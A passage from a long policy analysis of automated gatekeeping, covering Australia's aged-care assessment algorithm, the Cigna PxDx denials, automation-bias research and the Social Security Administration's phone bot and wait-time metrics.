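If the assessor made a mistake, the official who approves the result has 42 days to request a correction. Margaret or her registered supporter can also write to the department within 28 days of the decision notice to ask for a review.

Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that these review requests have risen almost sixfold. Of the requests with listed outcomes, the department upheld the original decision in 92 and changed or set it aside in 132. Applicants withdrew another 215, and 102 came from people without legal standing, perhaps including relatives who hadn't registered as supporters. So applicants won about 59% of the reviews that reached a decision, but only 24% of all requests with listed outcomes.

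A review can help Margaret if her form is wrong. It is less likely to help if the form is right, because the department's legal advice is that the rules allow only the ongoing level the tool produces, and the reviewer presumably has to apply those rules too.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026, which EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and hadn't explained how answers determine its results. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which the government used averaged income figures to demand money from welfare recipients. One called for plain-language explanations, a route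 to review and public access to algorithms, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions.

The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more transparent. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be true, because even a simple formula is opaque to people who can't see it. The department published more about the algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman couldn't yet tell whether outsiders could use the new information to reproduce a result. The investigation didn't test whether the results were clinically correct or count how often they were wrong.

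Politicians have been trying to restore the override. On 2 July the Senate passed a private member's bill that, according to HelloCare (2026), would let assessors vary a result they judged inaccurate. The bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and let people assessed since November 2025 seek reassessment. The same day, Rae announced a narrower route that lets assessment organisations refer cases to the head of the department. The Ombudsman recommended a power to substitute decisions that are clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests, but the department only "noted" the recommendation.

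In late November a parliamentary committee also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithm, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee wants immediate changes to the law. For now, the government plans to open its route for exceptional cases in January 2027 and publish an independent review in the first half of that year. The median time from application to the start of ongoing services was already 347 days, according to the Inspector-General, so a second assessment could use up more of the time Margaret can safely spend at home.

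Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a similar move in Australia's disability insurance scheme, the NDIS, towards computer-guided tools that generate a budget after an assessment of a person's needs. Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that staff would have no discretion to change the budget, and that the appeals tribunal could order a new assessment but not set a different amount. Someone who objected to the formula could therefore win an appeal and get the same budget again.

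### Errors of evidence, coding and policy

Margaret could end up at level 3 for several different reasons, and the remedy depends on which it is.

| Type of error | What happened to Margaret | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | She told the assessor by phone that she managed fine | A home visit, a talk with her daughter and an amended form |
| Coding | The software ignored the answer about going out at night | Test cases that compare the software's results with the written rules |
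| Policy | The rules give too little weight to supervision | A human override, or new rules |

Errors of policy are the hardest to challenge. If the rules do put Margaret at level 3, she hasn't been wrongfully denied in the legal sense, however unsafe she is. Two American cases show how different types of error can occur together.

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set weekly hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, a decision nurses had previously made with some discretion. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Litigation later exposed coding errors that left out diabetes and mishandled cerebral palsy. Her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, also described an assessor who recorded no foot problems for a man because he was missing a foot. Even if the code and the assessors' answers had been correct, some people would have received less care than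 before because of how many hours the state chose to give each group.

In 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm because officials hadn't followed the required public notice procedure for making a new rule. The ruling helped patients but didn't decide how much care anyone needed. The state replaced the algorithm with another assessment system.

From 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over every week. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including those she claimed for. The arithmetic is correct, but the average is poor evidence of what she earned in any one week. The agency then made a policy error by sending questionnaires, often to online accounts that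 people no longer checked, and treating silence as a sign of fraud.

A later review by the state of Michigan found that about 85% of some 40,000 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong. Among about 22,600 findings with some human involvement, 44% were wrong. The state stopped making fraud findings without human review. In 2022 its Supreme Court held that victims could seek damages from the state for breaches of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. The agency had taken wages and tax refunds from some of the victims years before the state corrected its errors.

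### When AI helps to write the ruling

Tribunals that have adopted AI mostly use it to prepare decisions that a human then signs. In 2024, Nevada's employment department contracted with Google for a system that reads the transcript and evidence from an unemployment appeal and drafts a ruling. Officials said this could take about five minutes instead of three hours. Under the plan, a human referee hears the appeal, checks the draft and issues the decision. The agency chooses whether to use the tool, so claimants have no say in whether a person or the system writes the first draft.

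A mistake in that draft could be hard to undo. Nevada courts generally accept a referee's findings of fact if there is evidence to support them. If the software wrote that a worker had ignored two warnings when she had received only one, and the referee missed the error, a court might never re-examine the question. The worker would have to spot the error herself and show that the record didn't support the finding.

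In commercial arbitration, parties have more choice. The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes argued entirely on paper. Both sides must agree to use it, so either can insist on an ordinary arbitrator instead. When they do use it, a human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft and signs the award. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators advised its members in 2025 not to hand their decision-making power to AI.

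Consent would mean less if companies put AI arbitration into standard contracts, as many already do with ordinary arbitration. A builder and a developer can bargain over such a clause, but someone who clicks "I agree" to open a bank account usually can't, and might find out years later that the only way to complain is through an AI system.

People seeking asylum have the least choice and often the most to lose. The UK Home Office tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews for caseworkers, and published its evaluation in April 2025. The tool saved about 23 minutes per case, but the Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview. A caseworker still made each decision, but applicants couldn't choose one who worked without the tool. Working without the summary would take a caseworker slightly longer, while an omitted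 threat or a muddled date could lead to a refusal that sends someone back to danger.

Canada uses software earlier in the process, to sort some applications for visitor visas. The software can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility criteria, and an officer then checks for other reasons to refuse, such as a criminal record. Applicants can't opt out of the sorting, but only an officer can refuse them, and the immigration department says the software never recommends a refusal.

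### Is a uniform score fairer?

Human decisions on similar cases can vary widely. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami's immigration court had an 88% chance of success before one judge and 5% before another. Differences between the cases cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide. The Australian department makes a milder version of this argument when it says that an algorithm gives people with similar needs the same funding, wherever they live and whoever assesses them.

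This argument can be strong, as a hypothetical example shows. Of 1,000 applicants, 950 have ordinary needs and 50 are like Margaret. Assessors working alone put half of all applicants one level too high or too low. The algorithm gets every ordinary case right but puts all 50 unusual ones two levels too low. It makes 50 errors to the assessors' 500, and its errors add up to 100 levels, a fifth of the assessors' total.

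But the algorithm's errors all affect people with the same kind of need, and all go in the same direction. Margaret can't hope for a more perceptive assessor next time. Suppose assessors could override the algorithm, and they corrected 40 of the 50 unusual cases but placed 30 ordinary ones a level too high or too low. Errors would fall from 50 to 40, and most of the remaining ones would be smaller. If the assessors misplaced 300 ordinary cases instead, the override would do more harm than good. So the value of discretion depends on how well assessors recognise the cases that the form doesn't fit.

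The department probably has data on this already. Assessors could adjust results before November 2025, and the software prompts for a reason whenever someone overrides it. Independent clinicians could review a sample of those cases, without knowing whether the assessor or the algorithm had chosen each level, and judge which level was closer to what the person needed.

The algorithm scores identical answers identically, but its results are less consistent than they seem because two assessors may give different answers about the same person. One might ask Margaret whether she can wash and write "yes", while another might see a dry towel and an unopened bar of soap in her bathroom and write "no". To measure consistency properly, the department would need to have two assessors visit the same people separately and compare the resulting levels.

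An override could favour people who already have the most support, because confident and persistent families may get more out of a sympathetic assessor. Other people may also wait longer if assessors mostly adjust levels upwards, since funding is limited, as the department points out. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) calls for human oversight alongside transparency and review, which would at least make favouritism easier to detect.

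I expect the best design would start from the algorithm's level and let assessors raise or lower it if they give a written reason. Auditors could then compare override rates between regions and assessors, and look for groups whose levels assessors keep raising. If hundreds of assessors independently raised the level for people with dementia who can still dress themselves, the department would have good reason to change the rule for everyone, including those whose assessors hadn't noticed the problem.

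## What the human reviewer adds

The operators of many AI gatekeeping schemes promise that a human makes every adverse decision. In WISeR, for example, a clinician has to confirm each refusal, and some laws require the same of insurers. But a person can sign a refusal without opening the file, so human confirmation doesn't guarantee the fresh review that claimants may expect.

### What a reviewer needs

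Suppose software drafts a refusal of a spinal injection because it found no evidence that the patient had tried physiotherapy. On page 41 of the 60-page file, a physiotherapist wrote "HEP x 8 wks, no change", meaning that eight weeks of a home exercise programme didn't help. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needs the original record, because the software's summary leaves the note out, and enough time to reach page 41. She also has to know the field well enough to understand the abbreviation and judge whether home exercise satisfies the policy. Finally, she needs the authority to approve the request and assurance that her employer won't penalise her for it.

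If any of these is missing, the refusal will probably stand. Penalties are the hardest to see from outside because they needn't appear in any rule. A manager who ranks reviewers by files closed per hour penalises the one who reads to page 41, and naviHealth's reported targets for length of stay could have put similar pressure on staff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book on the law and technology of AI, recommends that reviewers be free to override the machine without harming their careers, and that their training include cases the machine got wrong.

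Small differences in effort also affect whether people disagree with an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. A review screen would create the same problem if it let reviewers confirm a refusal with one click but required a written explanation for an approval. One remedy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is to require reviewers to give a reason for agreeing with the machine too.

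### How many errors a review removes

Suppose software produces 100 denials, of which 20 are wrong. The number of wrongful denials left after review is:

**20 × (1 − share of cases examined × share of errors caught in those cases)**

A reviewer who examines every case afresh and catches 70% of the errors leaves 6 of 20 wrongful denials in place. If she examines a random tenth of the cases and signs the rest without reading them, she leaves 18.6 on average. An insurer could truthfully describe both workflows as human review.

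| Share of cases examined | Share of errors caught in those cases | Wrongful denials left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 6 |
| 100% | 35% | 13 |
| 10% | 70% | 18.6 |
| 10% | 100% | 18 |

Hiring better doctors achieves very little if they have time to review only a tenth of the files. Choosing the right tenth would help more. If 20 denials were wrong and the software sent ten of them to a reviewer who caught 70%, 13 would remain. But software that could identify its own mistakes that well would probably have made fewer of them.

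### Cigna's PxDx

The US insurer Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", shows how little a reviewer's signature can involve. PxDx checks bills by matching codes. It does this after treatment, so it isn't prior authorization. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the system in March 2023, drawing on internal records and interviews with former staff.

Typically, a nurse at an insurer screened a claim, and a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, reviewed it before a denial. This review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small bills. With its PxDx system, Cigna instead listed the diagnoses that justified each test or treatment, and software picked out claims that didn't match. Medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it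 "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the documents. That is about 100 hours of work. At ten minutes a claim, the same reviews would have taken 50,000 hours, or nearly 150 doctors working full-time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims. Each month the company sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

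A proper review would have removed much of the financial benefit. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a doctor's review of each claim had cost $200, Cigna would have lost money by denying them.

Having a doctor review the individual case didn't guarantee a sensible decision. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received a PxDx denial for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer eventually sided with him, and Cigna paid.

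Cigna (2023) replied that the reporting misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. It said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures and that the check happens after patients have been treated. Most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, because doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill them. In a fuller statement, Cigna said the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It said its medical directors review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny claims, since the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs.

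The point about treatment matters because a surprise bill usually does less harm than a cancelled operation. But the 94% figure doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the other 6%. Cigna says its doctors do, though Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. A medical director with nothing to gain from a denial may still sign quickly if the company measures speed.

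Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. They argued that their plans promised a decision by a medical director, and Cigna answered that its medical directors did make the decisions, using the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this defence in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans' wording doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

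At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. He found that none of the six plaintiffs had properly stated a claim for unpaid benefits. Three of them also couldn't pursue their claims about PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system hadn't handled their bills and they had no evidence that it had. Courthouse News reported that claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition went forward.

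By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two remaining plaintiffs and the company asked the court to make the plaintiffs' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action due on October 29, with further briefs due until March 2027. The schedule then in force put the trial on November 30, 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. In the California order, the court interpreted the plan's promise, but it had yet to establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

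### When reviewers accept bad advice

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

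Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

Some of that gap may come from losing useful help rather than from automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice. A comparison with no AI would separate the two effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included this comparison. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than having no AI. The same review reports that explaining the AI's recommendation to users doesn't reliably solve the problem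 and sometimes increases their trust in a wrong answer.

Experience partly protects reviewers against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

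Other studies found smaller effects. In an experiment with pathology images, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that AI improved performance overall and measured automation bias at about 7%. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a change. It did seem to make the resulting errors worse. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for bias was weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, perhaps because the paid online participants in other studies had little reason to check the AI's work.

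*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides some reassuring evidence from real clinics. In this randomised trial, some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. Their clinical notes were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without it, which suggests that they weren't copying its conclusions. But the analysis didn't look separately at cases where the chatbot was wrong.

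None of these experiments tested insurance reviewers, so we can't use the experiments' figures directly in the calculation for 100 denials. An insurer's reviewer may see hundreds of drafts a week, most of them correct, and seldom learn what happened to the patient. Those conditions seem more likely to encourage automation bias than a 75-minute exercise with six cases.

One proposed remedy is to show the AI's advice only when the system is confident. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) tested this approach with clinicians. Withholding uncertain advice reduced the harm overall but led clinicians to miss more of what they were looking for.

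### When reviewers reject good advice

People also ignore machines that are right. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Reviewers at a gatekeeper could make the same mistake by dismissing evidence from the software that a patient qualifies.

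Courts have more experience of people overruling algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites several studies which found that people frequently override algorithmic recommendations. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The review also cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm, so a rule against overruling it would lose their contribution.

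Overrides can be unfair as well as inaccurate. *Man and machine* cites sentencing research in which a defendant's race, age, employment and marital status all predicted overrides of the algorithm's advice. A benefits office that lets staff override an algorithm should therefore check whose results they change.

### Green's argument and the reply

Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that a weak human check can be worse than none. He cites evidence that people don't reliably catch algorithms' mistakes. If they don't, requiring human oversight leaves most of the harm in place while making officials and the public feel safer. An agency can then adopt a flawed system it might otherwise have had to reject, and avoid responsibility for the resulting harm.

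Michigan's fraud findings give some support to this view. Human involvement may have lowered the error rate, but 44% of the findings that involved a person were still wrong, so that involvement was not proof that the findings were sound. Reviewers also can't correct a harmful rule they have to apply, as in Margaret's case.

The best reply to Green comes from a field experiment in US child protection. In *Better Together?* (2025), researchers let the teams that allocate investigations consult an algorithmic tool for some of 4,681 reports about families, chosen at random. The teams kept all their usual information. Access to the tool improved efficiency and may have reduced disparities between groups of children. Hundreds of social workers took part while making real decisions, so this is stronger evidence about practice than a laboratory task.

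However, the experiment compared people who had an algorithm with people who didn't. It didn't test whether staff could catch wrongful refusals that a machine had already drafted, which is what reviewers at an AI gatekeeper usually have to do. It shows that humans and algorithms can work well together in one arrangement, but Green's objection still applies to agencies that assume, without testing, that their own arrangement works.

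### Testing the reviewers

The override rate, the share of machine recommendations that reviewers reverse, is the simplest figure to collect. In the example with 20 wrongful denials out of 100, the reviewer who examines every case would reverse 14, while the one who examines a tenth of them would reverse one or two. But if only two of the 100 denials were wrong, reversing one or two would be a good result. An overseer therefore needs independent clinicians to estimate the machine's error rate from a random sample of cases, including denials the reviewer confirmed.

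The time spent on each case can show that a real review was impossible, as at Cigna. The overseer should look at the whole distribution of times, because an average can hide very short reviews. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on one case in ten and five seconds on each of the others averages just over a minute. Software logs could also show whether the reviewer opened the original record.

The overseer can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. Independent clinicians prepare realistic files for patients who clearly qualify, and the overseer adds a draft refusal to each and mixes them into the reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer catches 35 of 50, her estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The overseer should also plant correct refusals, because otherwise a reviewer who approved every patient would get a perfect score. The files must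 be fictional so that no real patient is refused because of the test.

The overseer could measure the AI's influence by having reviewers decide a random sample of cases before they see its recommendation. If they refuse 60% of those cases but 80% of similar cases where they see the recommendation first, the recommendation is changing their decisions. Independent clinicians would still have to judge which decisions were better, since the AI may have found something the reviewers missed.

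These tests cost money, and a payer that saves money by refusing claims has little reason to look for wrongful refusals. A regulator could require the tests and publish each payer's catch rate and the number of cases it is based on. Claimants would then know how often a reviewer catches a mistake like the one on page 41.

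## Getting from the machine to a person

A claimant can also lose a service without receiving a refusal that a reviewer could catch. In 2025 Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote town on Alaska's south-central coast, needed to give the US Social Security Administration (SSA) new bank details. *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, an article by AARP, the association for older Americans, reports that she repeatedly called her local office and the national helpline without reaching a person. She requested a callback and says it never came. The agency's website didn't recognise her middle initial and locked her out. Her old account was closed and her payments had stopped. The Anchorage office was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A US senator's office eventually got the problem fixed.

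Nobody had decided that Taylor wasn't entitled to her money, so she had no decision to appeal, and an audit of the agency's denials would have missed her case.

### Rationing without refusal

An institution with too few staff or too little money can turn people down, or it can let the process wear them out. Waiting is the most familiar way this happens, but repeated forms and requests for documents can also make some people give up. Identity checks can block people with valid claims. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a woman whose payments stopped after her bank changed its routing number, because the SSA had flagged her account for possible fraud. She borrowed money from her family and had to travel 30 minutes to an office to prove who she was.

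Callers can also get stuck in loops. John McGing, a former SSA employee, called the agency to ask how his son could avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The phone bot kept giving him stock answers to other questions, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached a human only when the bot seemed to malfunction.

Small losses at each step add up. If nine in ten people get past each of five steps, only 59% get past all five. A manager who looks at any one step sees a 90% success rate, and no step produces a refusal. An understaffed agency with a badly designed phone menu can ration access as effectively as one that does so deliberately.

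### How a hand-off works, and where it breaks

The SSA introduced its current phone bot in April 2025. It greets people who call the national 800 number and asks how it can help. The main audit of the service, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), describes a conversational chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. Callers can also use automated services for tasks such as replacing a Medicare card or checking a claim. For anything else, they need a hand-off, which is a transfer from the AI system to a human.

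At the SSA, a caller can trigger a hand-off by saying "agent", but only if she knows the word and the system recognises it. In one of about 25 test calls by AARP, the caller asked how to estimate her benefit. The bot directed her to the website and said she could hang up if she was finished. When she asked again, it gave much the same answer but added that people who couldn't apply online could say "agent". Kristen Dama, a legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told AARP that the bot cut off some of her clients when it treated their questions as answered, but that it had improved dramatically since its launch.

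In the 2025 fiscal year (October 2024 to September 2025), the SSA offered a callback to anyone in the queue whose expected wait was longer than five minutes. The system tried each number three times. If staff hadn't reached a caller by the end of the day, the agency cancelled the request and the caller had to start again, which may be what happened to Taylor.

The person who picks up needs to know what the caller has already explained. A cold transfer passes on none of this, so the caller has to start again. That is annoying for someone with a simple question, but much worse for a man with memory problems who managed to explain his overpayment once and may not be able to do so again.

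Finally, the human must have the authority to help. In 2025 the SSA began sharing calls among its local offices, so a call to one office could ring in another. Michigan Public's *Your call to a local Social Security office may be picked up* (2025) quotes a field-office employee in the Chicago region as saying she couldn't clear a case belonging to another office. These callers had passed every earlier step and reached a person who could read their file but not change it.

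Many of the employees reassigned to the phones had only a few hours of training, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, a critical analysis from a left-leaning think tank. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* says the agency plans to match callers with staff who have the right expertise. That would directly address the problem of callers reaching poorly trained staff, provided that the bot identifies the reason for each call accurately enough to choose the right queue.

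### What the waiting times leave out

The SSA's main measure of its phone service, the average speed of answer, fell from 27.6 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 15 minutes in fiscal 2025. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news summary of the agency's announcement, gives 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, with automation handling 40% of calls.

The inspector general recalculated the 2025 figures and found them accurate. But the average counts callers who accept the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes. That year employees answered 9.3 million callers who had stayed on hold and called back 23.8 million others, who waited 109 minutes on average. Adding the callback time gives:

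**15 minutes + (23.8 ÷ 33.1) × 109 minutes ≈ 93 minutes**

So the average caller who reached an employee waited about an hour and a half, six times as long as the headline figure. Waiting for a callback is easier than staying on hold, since people can do other things, but a care worker who can't answer her phone during a shift may lose her place.

Waits fell during the year. In September 2025 the average speed of answer was 7 minutes and the average callback took 62 minutes. If the same share of callers took callbacks, the full wait was a little over 50 minutes. Some of the improvement came from staff rather than software. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the 800 number, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes in a month.

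In August 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) announced an average wait of 0.6 minutes for July and no busy signals for four months. Service may have been excellent if the agency still offers callbacks only when it expects a wait of more than five minutes, since quiet lines would then mean few callbacks and nearly everyone would get through in seconds. But because callbacks count as zero, the average would also be 0.6 minutes if nine in ten callers took callbacks and the rest held for six minutes. Callback times would show which is closer, but the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities noted in March 2026 that the agency no longer published them.

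The agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, partly explained that choice in 2025, when he told House lawmakers that statistics on call waits were "discouraging" and might put people off calling, KFF Health News reported. He has a point, because someone who sees a two-hour wait may give up on a question the bot could have answered in a minute. But removing the figures also makes it harder for people outside the agency to tell whether the waits have gone away.

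Waiting can also move to a part of the process that nobody times. LaPointe, a critic of the agency, gave an example to Government Executive (2025). People who needed a replacement Social Security card used to wait 30 minutes in the lobby and get the card by post in about two weeks. Now, she said, they waited 21 minutes in the lobby but then received an appointment an average of 35 days away.

### Who got through in 2026

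The most detailed recent figures come from a table the Social Security Administration sent to Senator Collins. It covers October through April of each fiscal year.

| Callers served, October to April | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 number, by staff | 16.3 million | 22.9 million |
| 800 number, by self-service | 6.7 million | 13.2 million |
| Local offices, by staff | 14.7 million | 11.8 million |
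| Local offices, by self-service | none | 5.7 million |

Staff served 12% more callers in total in 2026 than in 2024, even though the agency had 15% fewer permanent full-time employees. These figures don't quite fit the view, sometimes voiced by critics, that the bot replaces human help. But about three quarters of the overall increase came from self-service, and staff at local offices, which handle the cases that the national line often can't, served 20% fewer callers.

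The 800 number received about 48 million calls in each period. Subtracting the callers served leaves 25 million calls without service in 2024 and 12 million in 2026. That drop is a real achievement, but one call in four in 2026 still ended with neither an employee nor a completed self-service task. At local offices, the same subtraction leaves 14.6 million of 32.1 million calls, or 46%. Many of these will be repeat attempts by the same people, so the share of people who never got help is probably smaller.

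Independent test calls are scarcer and older. In June 2025, staff for Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and a prominent critic of the agency's leadership, made more than 50 calls. Her office reported that over half never reached a human, mostly because the line dropped while the caller was on hold, and that the wait on the rest averaged 102 minutes. The sample is too small to give a precise failure rate, and the service has changed a lot since, but the average wait is close to the 93 minutes that the agency's own data imply for the year.

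Fortune (2026) quotes Bisignano as promising that people who phone will have technology available "or you can talk to somebody on the phone". This is the right promise, and a good test of it would be how long callers wait, after asking for a person, to reach someone who can act on their case.

### When giving up counts as success

Call centres use the term "containment" for the share of contacts that automation closes without a human. In its performance report, the SSA credits its AI phone system with "improving call containment" and reducing its agents' workload. Containment is easy to measure and roughly tracks the money saved on staff, but it is a poor proxy for solved problems because it also counts callers who give up.

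Suppose a bot can solve the problems of 300 out of 1,000 callers. The operator then makes the option to speak to a person harder to find.

| | Human easy to reach | Human hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Bot solves the problem | 300 | 300 |
| Caller gives up | 100 | 200 |
| Caller reaches a person | 600 | 500 |
| **Closed without a human** | **40%** | **50%** |

Containment has risen by ten points, even though the bot is no better than before and 100 more people have gone without help. Repeat calls distort the figure further. If a woman gives up on the bot four times and reaches an employee on her fifth call, four of her five calls count as contained, giving the bot a containment rate of 80% even though it never solved her problem.

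The SSA separately reported 3.8 million calls between May and September 2025 in which people left the automated system without giving a response or completing a task, so it doesn't count every hang-up as a success. But based on the auditors' description, the count of callers served seems to include those who ask a question, hear an irrelevant answer and hang up. Dama recalled that when a client asked whether the agency had processed a request about an overpayment, the bot replied with information about railroad retirement and domestic partnerships.

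Until April 2025 the agency counted automated responses instead of calls, so a person who asked about a replacement card and then about the location of an office could count twice. The 68 million callers it reported serving in fiscal 2025, and the 65% increase on the year before, may therefore include some double counting. Because the counting method changed, the apparent fall in self-service since early 2025 is also weak evidence of a real decline.

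The agency surveys callers about whether it resolved their problem, and 87% of respondents in fiscal 2025 said it did so on the first contact. However, it offered the survey only to people who had spoken to an employee. Callers whom the bot had sent away could comment on the website, where their comments appeared alongside feedback about every other part of the service.

In July 2025 four senators asked how the bot determines that it has answered a question before it hangs up, and which measures define its success (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Wyden, Sanders, Gillibrand Demand Answers on “Reckless” AI Tool Rollout*, 2025). An agency could answer much of this with records it already has. It could check whether a "contained" caller rang again within two weeks, visited an office or completed the transaction online. Staff could then phone a few hundred randomly chosen callers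 who did none of these and ask what happened. This would cost very little compared with a system that handles tens of millions of calls.

### Can hassle be useful?

Economists have a serious argument for some hassle. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser pointed out that a government often can't see who needs help most. If it makes everyone queue, people with little need may decide that the benefit isn't worth the trouble, which leaves more money for the rest. The better targeting can be worth more than the time wasted in the queue.

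People go through with a claim if it is worth more to them than avoiding the hassle. Suppose most people would give up $100 to avoid the time and frustration of a series of phone calls. Someone who would gain $50 drops out, and someone who would gain $2,000 persists, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would hope. But a man with severe depression may find the calls so hard that he gives up the $2,000. Illness and poverty increase the need for help, and they can also make it harder to ask for, because of pain, limited prepaid phone minutes or an employer who won't allow personal calls. If this effect is strong enough, the people who persist are the ones best able to endure the hassle rather than the ones who most need help.

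Two good studies point to different answers about which effect dominates. Zarek Brot-Goldberg and colleagues examined prior authorization for drugs in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (2023). Medicare randomly assigns many low-income people to a default drug plan, and plans differ in which drugs need approval. So people in plans that restrict a drug should be similar, on average, to people in plans that don't.

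The approval requirement reduced use of a restricted drug by 26.8%. About half of the patients it deterred took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. The restrictions saved $96 a year per person in drug spending, or 3.6%, and added about $10 in paperwork costs. The researchers conclude that the savings probably exceeded the value that patients placed on the drugs they lost.

That last step depends on inferring how much patients valued a drug from the choices they made. This is a standard method, but it is weakest for the people this objection is about. If someone gives up on a prescription because she is too ill or confused to pursue it, that is weak evidence of how much the drug would have helped her. The 26.8% also includes patients whose plans refused them, so hassle caused only part of it.

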